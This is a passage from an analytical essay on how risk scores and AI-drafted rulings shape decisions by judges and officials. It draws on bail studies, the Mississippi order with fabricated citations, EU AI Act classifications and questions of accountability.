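These rulings do not show how judges behave when nobody appeals. Rengifo (2021), in *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, analyzed a random sample of 372 hearings observed in two New Jersey courts after the reform. Prosecutors asked for a departure from the recommended monitoring in 16 percent of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision. In 39 percent of cases, observers recorded at least one sign of reduced review, such as the judge not openly telling defendants their scores and conditions. The duty to explain evidently did not stop judges from departing toward stricter supervision. The figures cover only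 two courts, and a judge who skips part of the script may still have thought about the case.

New Jersey judges who follow a recommendation can still be reversed for poor reasoning. In a case the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 2018, a judge had listed the recommendation against release among the reasons for detaining a defendant. The Appellate Division reversed because the judge had not considered the defendant's age, level of past criminal involvement and community ties. But this check works only if someone appeals, and neither side has much reason to appeal a routine release on the recommended terms.

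### The Home Office's immigration tool

Britain's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, has used a similar rule in software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. According to the department's description in a decision notice from the Information Commissioner's Office, the tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff could consider next. The stated aim is to save staff time searching for the next case.

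Privacy International, a campaign group, reported in October 2024 that the Home Office's training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Privacy International opposes the system, but on this point it relied on documents the Home Office disclosed.

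How much this matters depends on what happens after an official accepts. If the tool only suggests which file to open, and someone then decides the case on its merits, accepting its suggestion without explanation does limited harm, though it still affects who faces enforcement first, as the French software affected who faced a benefits inspection. If the recommendation concerns a bail condition, accepting it may be most of the decision. A New Jersey judge also hears from a prosecutor and usually a defense lawyer, either of whom can challenge the recommendation, whereas nobody is present to object when an immigration official clicks "accept".

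### Arguments for explaining only departures

The practical argument for requiring explanations only for departures is that it saves time. In the mid-Atlantic city where Angelova and colleagues studied bail, judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations. At that rate, an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year would have to explain 1,800 of them. At two minutes each, this would take 60 hours, compared with 333 hours for explaining every decision.

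Fairness is another reason for judges to explain a departure. If the framework is public, a defendant who gets the recommended conditions can look up the rule that produced them, but one who gets something stricter can't find out why unless the judge explains.

The duty to explain should also discourage bad departures more than good ones. An official with a sound reason, such as "The employer reported March wages twice", can write it in a few seconds and anyone can check it, while an official who merely dislikes a claimant has to invent a reason. Where overrides tend to make decisions worse, as they apparently did for most of the mid-Atlantic judges, discouraging some of them helps. A modest requirement doesn't necessarily stop people from catching mistakes either. Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners were more likely to reject wrong scores than correct ones, even when they needed a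 supervisor's approval.

Finally, explanations help an agency find faults in its tool and its inputs, such as the miscounted pending charge in Jonathan Mercedes's report.

### What the explanations leave out

The same record gives a distorted picture of the tool's faults. Suppose the tool makes a wrong recommendation in 100 cases, and officials notice 40 of them. They explain their departures in those 40 cases. In the other 60, they follow the wrong recommendation and write nothing. An agency that relies on the explanations to improve its tool will fix the faults its staff already catch but miss the undetected ones, which are more dangerous.

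Agreeing also takes less work than disagreeing. An official in a hurry who is only fairly sure that a recommendation is wrong may let it stand, especially near the end of the day. The official would then appear in the statistics as having agreed with the tool.

Departing from an AI output takes time, but a bail judge may worry much more about who will take the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

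### Albright's model of blame

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, models this worry. A judge chooses between money bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail, and lenient bail, which requires no payment. The only costs in the model are to the judge's reputation. Money bail has an expected cost of

$$C_h = P_d \, c_d$$

where $P_d$ is the chance that the defendant stays in jail and $c_d$ is what that costs the judge. If the defendant pays, gets out and commits a crime, the judge loses nothing, because the harsher choice looks justified. Lenient bail costs

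$$C_l = P_m \, c_m$$

where $P_m$ is the chance that the defendant commits a crime or misses a hearing, and $c_m$ is the blame that follows. The judge sets money bail when it is the less costly choice, which means when

$$P_m > \frac{P_d \, c_d}{c_m}$$

Suppose half of defendants can't pay money bail, and a judge loses 2 units of reputation when a defendant is jailed and 10 when a defendant given lenient bail commits a new crime. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. If a law recommends lenient bail, the judge can blame the legislature when something goes wrong, and the loss from a new crime might fall to 5. The threshold rises to 20 percent, so the judge now gives lenient bail to everyone between 10 and 20 percent, even though the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

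A recommendation of money bail would have the opposite effect. A judge who rejected it would look reckless if the defendant committed a crime, so the cost might rise to 20 and the threshold would fall to 5 percent. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

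A duty to explain departures from the AI output gives the judge extra work each time, even if the defendant behaves perfectly. This burden is smaller than the blame the judge could face if things go wrong, and a good explanation may reduce that blame, since the judge can point to a reason written down at the time. The duty can therefore add to the pressure to comply or relieve some of it, depending on whether the judge has a reason that would withstand press scrutiny.

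### The Kentucky experiment

Albright could test a prediction of the model in Kentucky, where judges set bail by phone after a pretrial officer described the case. The officer could tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which came from a points total: low for 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 to 24. A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the score.

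If recommendations only give judges information, the law should have had no effect, because the risk level was already available to them. If recommendations reduce blame, lenient bail should have become more common only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Albright analyzed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail. After the law took effect, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. Even then, more than half of the decisions would still have gone against the recommendation, so judges could often resist the pressure to comply.

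After the law, defendants just below the cut-off between 13 and 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants below the cut-off and because those just above it more often had felony convictions. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large compared with the 16 percent of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

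The law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the increase could come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. To estimate how many there were, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label alone made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it. That suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. If $L$ is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation is

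$$R = 6.2 - 0.2L$$

The gap of 6.5 points before the law means $L$ is at most 8.1, so $R$ lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This is Albright's main result, an increase of 30 to 40 percent in lenient bail for people near the cut-off. The range is less certain than it looks because it treats each estimate as exact and the data cover less than three months before the law.

A simpler check supports it. Judges learned almost nothing new from the label "low risk" when a person arrested for a misdemeanor had no risk factors. The rate of lenient bail for these people still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

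The study is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence about why. A Kentucky judge who overrode the new recommendation also had to give a reason, so the measured effect includes any reluctance to explain. A few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, so judges probably didn't comply just to save time. But some may have complied because they thought they should respect the legislature's policy, whether or not complying protected them from blame. Albright's data cannot separate these motives.

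### Different responses for Black and white defendants

An earlier version of Albright (2024) found that the recommendation increased the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterward, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it. The gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

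Most of the racial difference in the effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed for differences in how individual judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. If one judge's caseload had a Black share 10 percentage points higher than another's, that judge's response was about 4 points smaller. Such judges may have felt that the law gave them less political protection, or they may have differed in experience or faced tougher elections.

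Individual explanations would not have revealed this pattern. A judge who says "flight risk" about a Black defendant in Louisville may seem as reasonable as a judge in a mostly white rural county who follows the recommendation without comment. A court can find the disparity only by comparing thousands of decisions by score, judge and race, including those that required no explanation.

### Scores as cover

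Interviews with judges suggest that Albright's model is at least partly right about their motives. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports how 27 judges in four large American courts described using risk scores in pretrial hearings. They were 44 percent of the judges assigned to these hearings in those courts. Several feared releasing someone who would then hurt another person and appear in the news, and judges in one county had a "rule" named after the local newspaper.

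One judge admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. Another described opening a file in court with no time to read it and going straight to the score. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Judges there usually began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they said they were deciding "despite" it and added a perfunctory remark about the case. That would probably satisfy a loosely worded duty to explain a departure.

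A judge who releases someone against a score can lose an election if that person commits a crime, but a judge who is harsher than the score suggests faces no such political risk. Esthappan concludes that scores help judges justify punitive decisions. The Kentucky results show that scores can also make leniency safer for judges, as they did for the judge with the unhappy victim. The interviews cannot show which effect is larger, since they record what judges said and not how their decisions changed.

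Judges' behavior around elections fits the same account. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who had followed detention recommendations more often just before an election returned to their usual rate soon afterward. The accuracy of the recommendations had not risen and fallen over the same period.

This imbalance is a good argument for requiring explanations of harsh departures in particular. Fear of blame already discourages judges from releasing someone against a recommendation, so requiring a written explanation adds a second obstacle. When a judge wants stricter conditions than the tool recommends, as in most of the departures in Rengifo's sample, that requirement may be the only obstacle.

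### Recommendations that change preferences

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, treat the same pressure as a design problem. In most models of advice, a recommendation changes what the decision-maker believes, such as the risk of a new crime. In theirs, it can also change what the decision-maker wants, because a mistake made after departing from the recommendation hurts more than the same mistake made when there was no recommendation. The decision-maker then responds too strongly to the recommendation, even if it is accurate on average.

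In the earlier example, a judge with a threshold of 10 percent sees a defendant whose risk is 8 percent and would choose lenient bail. A recommendation of money bail lowers the threshold to 5 percent. If the judge then sets money bail without learning anything new about the defendant, the judge has given up a decision that was right by the judge's own standards, purely to avoid standing out.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the tool make a recommendation only when following it would probably improve on the judge's unaided decision. In unclear cases, the judge would then have no default to depart from, and so nothing to explain. Their result is mathematical and depends on people reacting to recommendations as the model assumes, which the evidence from Kentucky partly supports.

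Whether the pressure does harm also depends on whose standards are right. Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to set money bail less often, so moving their threshold was the purpose of the law. Judges had been giving lenient bail to only about a third of defendants, but about 90 percent qualified for the lenient recommendation. A state that trusts its framework more than its judges has a reason to make departures difficult, but one that expects judges to correct the framework should keep them easy.

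### Alternatives to one-sided reasons

The earlier example of an invented court, which separated influence from agreement, can also be used to compare the alternatives. Of the court's 100 decisions, 70 matched the recommendation and 30 did not. The output changed 14 of the 100, 11 toward the recommendation and 3 away from it.

| Who must explain | Explanations needed | Changed decisions explained, out of 14 |
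|---|---|---|
| Anyone who departs from the recommendation | 30 | 3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 14 |
| A random 10 percent | 10 | 1 or 2 on average |
| Anyone who changes a provisional judgment after seeing the output | 14 | 14 |

The one-sided duty works poorly here. Of the 30 explanations it requires, 27 concern decisions that the output did not affect, and none covers the 11 cases in which the output led a judge to comply.

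If decision-makers must give reasons whether they follow the tool or depart from it, agreeing no longer saves any writing. The best evidence for this approach comes from court practice. Wisconsin's judges must name the factors other than COMPAS that support a sentence, whichever way the score points. In New Jersey, a higher court reversed a detention decision that had ignored age and community ties, which shows that reasons for agreeing with a tool can help a higher court find an omission. Neither example shows how often a duty to explain changes decisions. The danger is that judges will adopt a formula, like the announcement at the start of Esthappan's hearings. A form could make this harder by asking for one fact that the tool did not use, or a statement that there was none.

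An agency could require officials to explain a random sample of their decisions, chosen after they have decided, so that they can't avoid giving reasons just by agreeing with the AI output. With 10,000 decisions and 8,200 agreements, a 5 percent sample would produce 410 explanations of agreement. If 4 percent of agreements rested on a mistake that an explanation would reveal, the agency would find about 16 such mistakes, enough to notice a recurring fault. This case for sampling rests on arithmetic, not measured results. An official who has to explain a decision a week later may also invent a tidier reason than the real one. A sample is also little use to someone like C.W. or the child's family if their case isn't in it, so a court would still need reasons in any case that someone appeals.

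With a **provisional judgment**, the official records a decision before seeing the output and explains any later change. Laboratory studies such as the bail experiment described earlier already measure influence this way, though not with judges deciding real cases. In court, a judge would have to hear both lawyers before recording the provisional decision, to avoid prejudging the case, and then open the recommendation. A judge who knows the framework well could guess its recommendation for a robbery charge and record that as the provisional decision, which would hide the influence again.

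The method also doesn't work for a tool that chooses which cases officials look at, as the Home Office's software may do, because officials can't form a provisional view of a file they haven't opened. The agency could instead mix in some files picked at random, without telling officials which are which, and compare how often they decide to act on each kind.

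## When the output is a draft judgment

A judge can write down a provisional decision before opening a one-line recommendation, then compare the two. The comparison is much harder when a language model has drafted the ruling. Hassan Travis's judge could list the recommendation against him as one of six grounds, but a draft supplies the facts, the law, the reasons and often the result together. It therefore influences the whole text, and a reader of the finished ruling can't tell which part came from the output.

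Overriding a draft also means editing it, and the size of the edit is a poor measure of disagreement. Suppose a model drafts a 5,000-word ruling that grants an eviction. If the judge rephrases 1,500 words but keeps the result, 30 percent of the text has changed without any override. The judge could reverse the result by inserting "not" before "granted", but the reasons would then contradict it, and most of the ruling would need rewriting. If approving the draft takes 20 minutes and replacing it takes three hours, that difference gives a busy judge a much stronger incentive to agree than any duty to explain a departure would.

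Checking a draft is slow because it makes so many separate claims. Suppose it contains 60 citations, quotations, names and dates, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 0.70$$

If a clerk catches nine errors in ten, the chance that an error remains in the draft falls to about 11 percent. But the clerk can check only what is in the draft, so checking it won't reveal that the tenant's best argument is missing.

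### Three uses in one eviction case

Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant who withheld three months' rent because of mold. The court file contains two emails in which the tenant complained about the mold. How much a language model influences the ruling depends largely on when the judge uses it.

Before deciding a case, a judge asks an AI to search for case law on withheld rent. The summary accurately describes four real rulings, all in favor of landlords, but omits one in favor of a tenant who had complained in writing. The judge still weighs the evidence and writes the ruling, but with a narrower view of what the law allows. Checking the citations afterward won't reveal the omission, because they are all correct. A lawyer for the tenant might supply the missing case, but a tenant without a lawyer probably won't.

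The model drafts a ruling in favor of the landlord before the judge has decided the case. The draft states that the tenant "never gave notice of the defect". The emails disprove this, but nothing in the draft prompts the judge to look for them. At worst, the judge signs the draft without reading it, and the output is the sole basis for the decision. Even a careful judge starts from a complete argument for one side.

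Suppose the judge reads the file, hears both parties, decides for the tenant because of the emails, and then tells the model to write that ruling. The model has little influence on the result, but its draft may add a reason the judge never had, such as that the landlord acted in bad faith. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't justify the conclusion in writing, and change their minds. A judge who has the model write the opinion loses this check, because a model can write fluent reasons for either side. Asking it to write the best ruling for the landlord as well would partly restore the check.

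Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the federal court in western Texas sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows well, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports. He also co-authored a Northwestern University survey in which more than 60 percent of 112 federal judges had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work. The researchers drew a random sample of 502 judges, according to PYMNTS, so most of the sample is missing from the results. If none of the missing judges had used AI, the share for the full sample would be about 13 percent. The 60 percent figure also counts any use, from a single search to a full draft.

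An early draft could pull a judge toward the model's own tendencies. *Judge AI* (2026) and its sequel, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated experiments on human judges with language models in their place. In the first, the model followed the law more strictly than the judges had, and resembled the law students who had taken part in one of the original experiments. In the second, other leading models also tended to follow precedent and disregard nonlegal factors. A judge who reads such a model's draft before deciding might therefore follow precedent more closely. Whether that improves the decision depends on whether the judge's departures from precedent would have been mistakes or sensible exceptions. The models decided these cases alone, so the experiments don't show how far a draft would move a judge.

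### The trial with Pakistan's judges

The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 districts to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and six 90-minute lectures on how to use it. Another 180 received the tool with a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. JudgeGPT searched about 128,000 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes and cited the passages it used so that judges could check them.

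Judges who had the specific training submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those with the tool and the general course. The chat logs correspond roughly to the three uses in the eviction case:

- Nearly 60 percent of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure.
- About a fifth asked the tool to write, edit or format something after the judge seemed to have settled the conclusion.
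- Another fifth handed over more of the judging, by asking the tool to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from the judge.

The last figure is the worrying one, because the trained judges had heard repeated warnings about the tool's limits. Training still seemed to help, because it shifted use toward summarizing and improving wording, and away from open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are more likely.

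Mehmood and colleagues also found that courts where more judges had been trained resolved more cases. In the median district, where about 20 percent of judges had received the tool and the training in the first round, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

The gain looks too large to be the tool's direct effect alone. If a fifth of the judges produced all of a 6.3 percent increase, each must have resolved about 32 percent more cases. Yet trained judges logged in only about 60 times in 40 weeks. They may have learned working habits that helped in other cases, or colleagues may have benefited too. Courts with many volunteers may also have been improving faster already. A lottery determined which volunteers got the tool, but a district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered. The estimate uses only one year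 of data after the training.

The evidence on quality is encouraging but indirect. A GPT model compared rulings that the same judge had written before and after the experiment, and rated the later ruling better in about 59 percent of comparisons for trained judges with the tool and 42 percent for judges without it. A language model may give higher ratings to prose that resembles its own. However, two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choices about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Appeals also measure quality, but it may take years to learn how many of these rulings higher courts reverse.

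None of this shows how often a draft changed who won, because the researchers randomized access to JudgeGPT but the judges chose when to ask for a draft. An experiment could measure a draft's influence directly by giving judges the same invented case file with a draft ruling for the landlord, a draft ruling for the tenant, or no draft. Suppose 50 percent of judges rule for the landlord without a draft, 62 percent after reading the draft for the landlord, and 41 percent after reading the draft for the tenant. The order in which judges saw the material would then matter a great deal. A fourth group could record a decision before opening a draft, to show how much of the effect deciding first removes.

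### Which court tools count as assisting a judge

The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk any system intended to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to facts. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is covered if it gives either kind of help and has a sufficiently direct link to the judge's reasoning, even if it never recommends a result. The table shows how the draft treats several tools, including some that qualify for the exemptions in Article 6(3).

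| What the tool does | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the file, the statutes and earlier cases | High-risk | It interprets the facts and law and applies one to the other |
| Drafts small-claims decisions from structured data and templates | High-risk, no exemption | Its work is too close to the decision |
| Selects precedents by analyzing the facts of the case | High-risk, no exemption | It helps the judge apply the law |
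| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not covered | It only retrieves |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered | It records without analyzing |
| Selects the key arguments from a transcript | May be high-risk | It evaluates what matters |
| Polishes the style of a judge's own ruling | Exempt, if covered at all | It improves finished human work |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists factual questions it missed | Exempt | It raises questions without answering them |

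These categories depend on a tool's purpose, not on how much damage a mistake could do. A transcript that drops the word "not" from a witness's answer could decide a case. The Commission accepts that such errors may affect people's rights, but leaves out transcription because the software isn't meant to interpret. A drafting tool interprets even when its sentences are accurate, because it has to choose which facts to mention and which rule to apply.

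The search summary in the eviction case could be either exempt or high-risk. A public database may summarize published decisions and remain exempt, but a tool that picks rulings because they fit the tenant's facts is high-risk. The same chatbot can do either task, depending on what the user asks.

A tool designed to write rulings that support a conclusion the judge has already stated would probably be high-risk too, because it writes the reasons rather than polishing finished work. The provider's intended purpose determines the classification, so a judge can't make a drafting system exempt by using it late in the process.

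Because the provision depends on a system's intended purpose, a general chatbot may not be high-risk under it if the provider doesn't intend the chatbot for courts, even if a clerk uses it to draft a judgment. The provision covers systems intended for use by judicial authorities or people acting on their behalf, not by the parties' lawyers or ordinary administrative bodies. A benefits office's drafting tool would come under the Act's separate entry on public benefits.

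### The Mississippi order

The best-documented failure in an American court involved a general-purpose tool. In June 2025, teachers, students and others challenged a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and universities. Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law on July 20. The appeals court later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The supposed plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

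The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, which still cited a case that does not exist. When the state asked the court to restore the original to the record, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical".

The public learned the cause only after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the judge in October. In his reply, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to synthesize public information from the docket, and that someone had then posted an early draft without the usual review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and maintained that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

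In his letter, he explains how an unfinished draft became an order, but not whether he had decided to block the law before the clerk began. At the appeal hearing, a judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Readers can't tell from the finished text, but a record of how the AI was used could have helped.

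| Entry in the record | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| The judge's view before the draft, with the time | Whether Wingate had already decided to block the law |
| The tool's version, the clerk's instructions and the documents supplied | Whether the tool had the complaint and the text of the law, or had to fill gaps |
| The generated text and later edits | Which false parties, quotations and declarations came from the tool, and which, if any, a person added |
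| A check of each name, quotation and citation against its source | That the review was missing when the order went onto the docket |
| The changes made for the corrected order | Whether anyone had looked up the nonexistent case the second time |

The clerk would have to save the generated text at the time, because the tool may produce different text if asked again. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models and concluded from more than 800,000 queries that answers are inconsistent over time.

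Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff to print and attach each cited case. Printing the cases should expose any that don't exist, but the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the complaint to catch an invented plaintiff. As the letter describes them, neither measure requires a record of what AI contributed.

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and sent the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The panel was concerned about the AI errors and also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues, which is a serious loss for plaintiffs who had no part in the drafting.

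In the same month as the Mississippi order, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in which he had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers had complained of invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. Neals (2025), the judge's own account, attributes the errors to a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI, but a ban doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know someone broke it. The ban had only been passed on by word of mouth, and he has since put it in writing.

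Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the corrected CorMedix opinion reached the same result. This is only weak evidence that the flawed research had no influence, because the judge had already publicly issued an opinion with that result, and changing the result would have been embarrassing. The same result from a judge who had never seen the first version would have been stronger evidence.

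### Who decides first, and who checks

Court rules on generative AI generally require a judge to decide, but are less clear about when the judge must do so. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarized its interim guidance for federal courts in a letter to Grassley. The guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. It leaves users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom. A judge who reads a draft, checks every citation and then agrees with the result could comply with the guidance as summarized without ever having formed a view alone.

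The full guidance was still unpublished in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The task force behind it had made 30 recommendations and expected to present more work within a year.

Under guidance revised in 2025, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name and should check information from AI tools before relying on it. Under Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, judges may use generative AI as support if they review the text and remain responsible for it.

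In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs in which the judge had included answers from ChatGPT. The Court found no violation of due process because he had used the tool after reaching and justifying his decision. It also held that judges must verify such material and be open about where they used it. However, an appeals court will rarely have reliable evidence of whether a judge decided before using the tool. A judge could supply some by saving a two-sentence conclusion before asking for a draft, though none of these rules clearly requires that.

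### Whether judges should disclose each use

Supporters of disclosure argue that people can't challenge an influence they don't know about. Mississippi's lawyers spotted false names and quotations within two days, but waited three months for an explanation. If the model had only left out a good argument, they might never have suspected its influence. Senator Grassley also objects to a double standard, since lawyers can't excuse an error-ridden brief by blaming junior staff. He wanted both judges to put their original orders back on the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Judges Wingate and Neals feared that people without lawyers would rely on the flawed versions. Marking them "withdrawn" would address most of that concern and keep the history public.

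Opponents reply that judges have never had to reveal which paragraphs a clerk drafted. The guidance in England and Wales likewise does not generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work. As Neals notes, common research tools now have AI built in, so a duty to disclose every use would put the same sentence at the end of nearly every ruling. Readers would soon ignore it, and they could not learn from it whether AI had checked the spelling or drafted the whole judgment.

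Judges who are open about using AI can also attract suspicion. In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit judge suggested in a footnote that Rodriguez had used AI improperly in an election case. Zeller (2026), in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, argues that the article the Fifth Circuit judge cited did not support this. If judges attract suspicion only when they talk about their methods, a voluntary disclosure system will mostly reveal the habits of confident judges.

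Judges in Brazil may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the court's system must automatically log its use in drafting, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This avoids cluttering rulings and doesn't rely on judges to disclose their use of AI. However, a losing party who sees no mention of AI has little reason to ask for the log, and the log can't capture a clerk's use of AI through a private account.

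A better rule would keep the automatic log and require public disclosure when a model assessed the case before the judge decided, or wrote part of the reasoning. Ordinary searches and spelling checks would only be logged. The disclosure also has to be specific. "The court used AI in preparing this ruling" would be true of all three versions of the eviction case. A more useful disclosure would say, "I decided for the tenant after the hearing. A language model then drafted paragraphs 4 to 11, and I checked each citation against its source." If the landlord appealed, the higher court could compare that statement with the times in the log.

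## Who answers for the decision

Suppose a model drafts an eviction ruling containing a factual error, and the judge signs it. A higher court can reverse the ruling, which helps the tenant, but it reviews only the judge's work. Neither the court administration that chose the drafting tool nor the company that built it is a party to the appeal.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, "the judge is accountable" is incomplete without saying for what, to whom and what consequences the judge may face. Four parties are answerable when an AI output influences a decision.

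| Party | Answers for | Usual forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | How they weighed the output in this case | A higher court or tribunal; for officials, a supervisor | Reversal, discipline, or a lost election for some judges |
| Agency or court administration | Choosing the tool, and giving staff the time, training and information to question it | Courts, auditors, the legislature | An order to stop, repayments, dismissals |
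| Provider | The tool's accuracy, and honest instructions about its limits | The agency as customer, and regulators | A lost contract, a fine, damages |
| Whoever set the decision framework | The policy choice in the rules | The legislature, voters, a court if the rule is unlawful | A rewritten rule, loss of office |

One body can fill two of these roles, or be both actor and forum. New Jersey's Supreme Court issues revisions to the state's bail framework and also hears appeals about it. The court still removed its own rule on sufficient evidence in 2018, but a defendant might reasonably prefer a forum that had not approved the rule.

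### Four cases

The example of an invented benefits office shows how responsibility shifts among the parties. The last column is a judgment about what tends to happen, not a measured result.

| Case | Example | Who could have prevented the harm | Who is likely to get the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound output wrongly ignored | The software correctly flags that a claimant has moved out. The official dismisses the flag unread, and the office overpays for ten months | The official, and the agency if most earlier flags were false | The official, whose override is on file, and the claimant, who gets the bill |
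| Wrong output followed | A duplicate wage entry raises the score, and the official suspends payment. The duplicate is visible in the file | The official, if there was time to open the file; the agency, which sets the time; the provider, which could screen for duplicates | The official |
| Wrong output that the official could not have detected | An update doubles the points for a recent move. The official sees only a score of 75 | The provider, by testing the update; the agency, by checking a sample of results | The official who signed, or nobody |
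| Policy choice hidden in the framework | The data and score are correct, but the rules recommend suspending payment before anyone has checked the claim | Whoever wrote the rule | "The algorithm", or the official |

When an official ignores a warning, the agency's share of the blame depends on how the tool has performed. If 90 of every 100 flags are false and each takes four minutes to check, an official spends 40 minutes for every real problem found and will probably stop reading the flags. Missing a real problem is still the official's mistake, but the agency could have foreseen it.

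Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was, according to Green, clearly incorrect. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The criticism of these two was fair, because they could have investigated properly. But the department's leaders had given officers the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

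When a policy choice is built into the framework, correcting individual decisions does not remove the cause. In 2017, ICE's detention software lost the ability to recommend release. An immigration judge could still free a detainee on bond, but the software remained unable to recommend release for the next person.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) provides a term for what happened to the Detroit officers. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technical system's reputation, whether or not anyone planned it.

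Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged that night and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

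Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to assigning blame according to who touched the controls last. In an agency, that person is the official who signed the decision. Suppose the benefits software makes 200 wrong recommendations in a year. In 80 of them, something in the file contradicts the output, and staff catch 50 of those. The office then issues 150 wrong decisions, each signed by an official. The officials could have prevented 30 of these, but only the people who built, tested or configured the software could have prevented the other 120.

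The idea fits judges less well than junior officials, because judges have their own legal authority and can usually ask for more evidence. The Kentucky bail results suggest that judges can also shift blame to the tool, by pointing to its recommendation when a released defendant commits a crime. An ICE officer whose supervisor can reverse every release lacks these advantages. Blame probably falls on whoever is least able to pass it on, which may be the tool in a court and the junior official in an agency.

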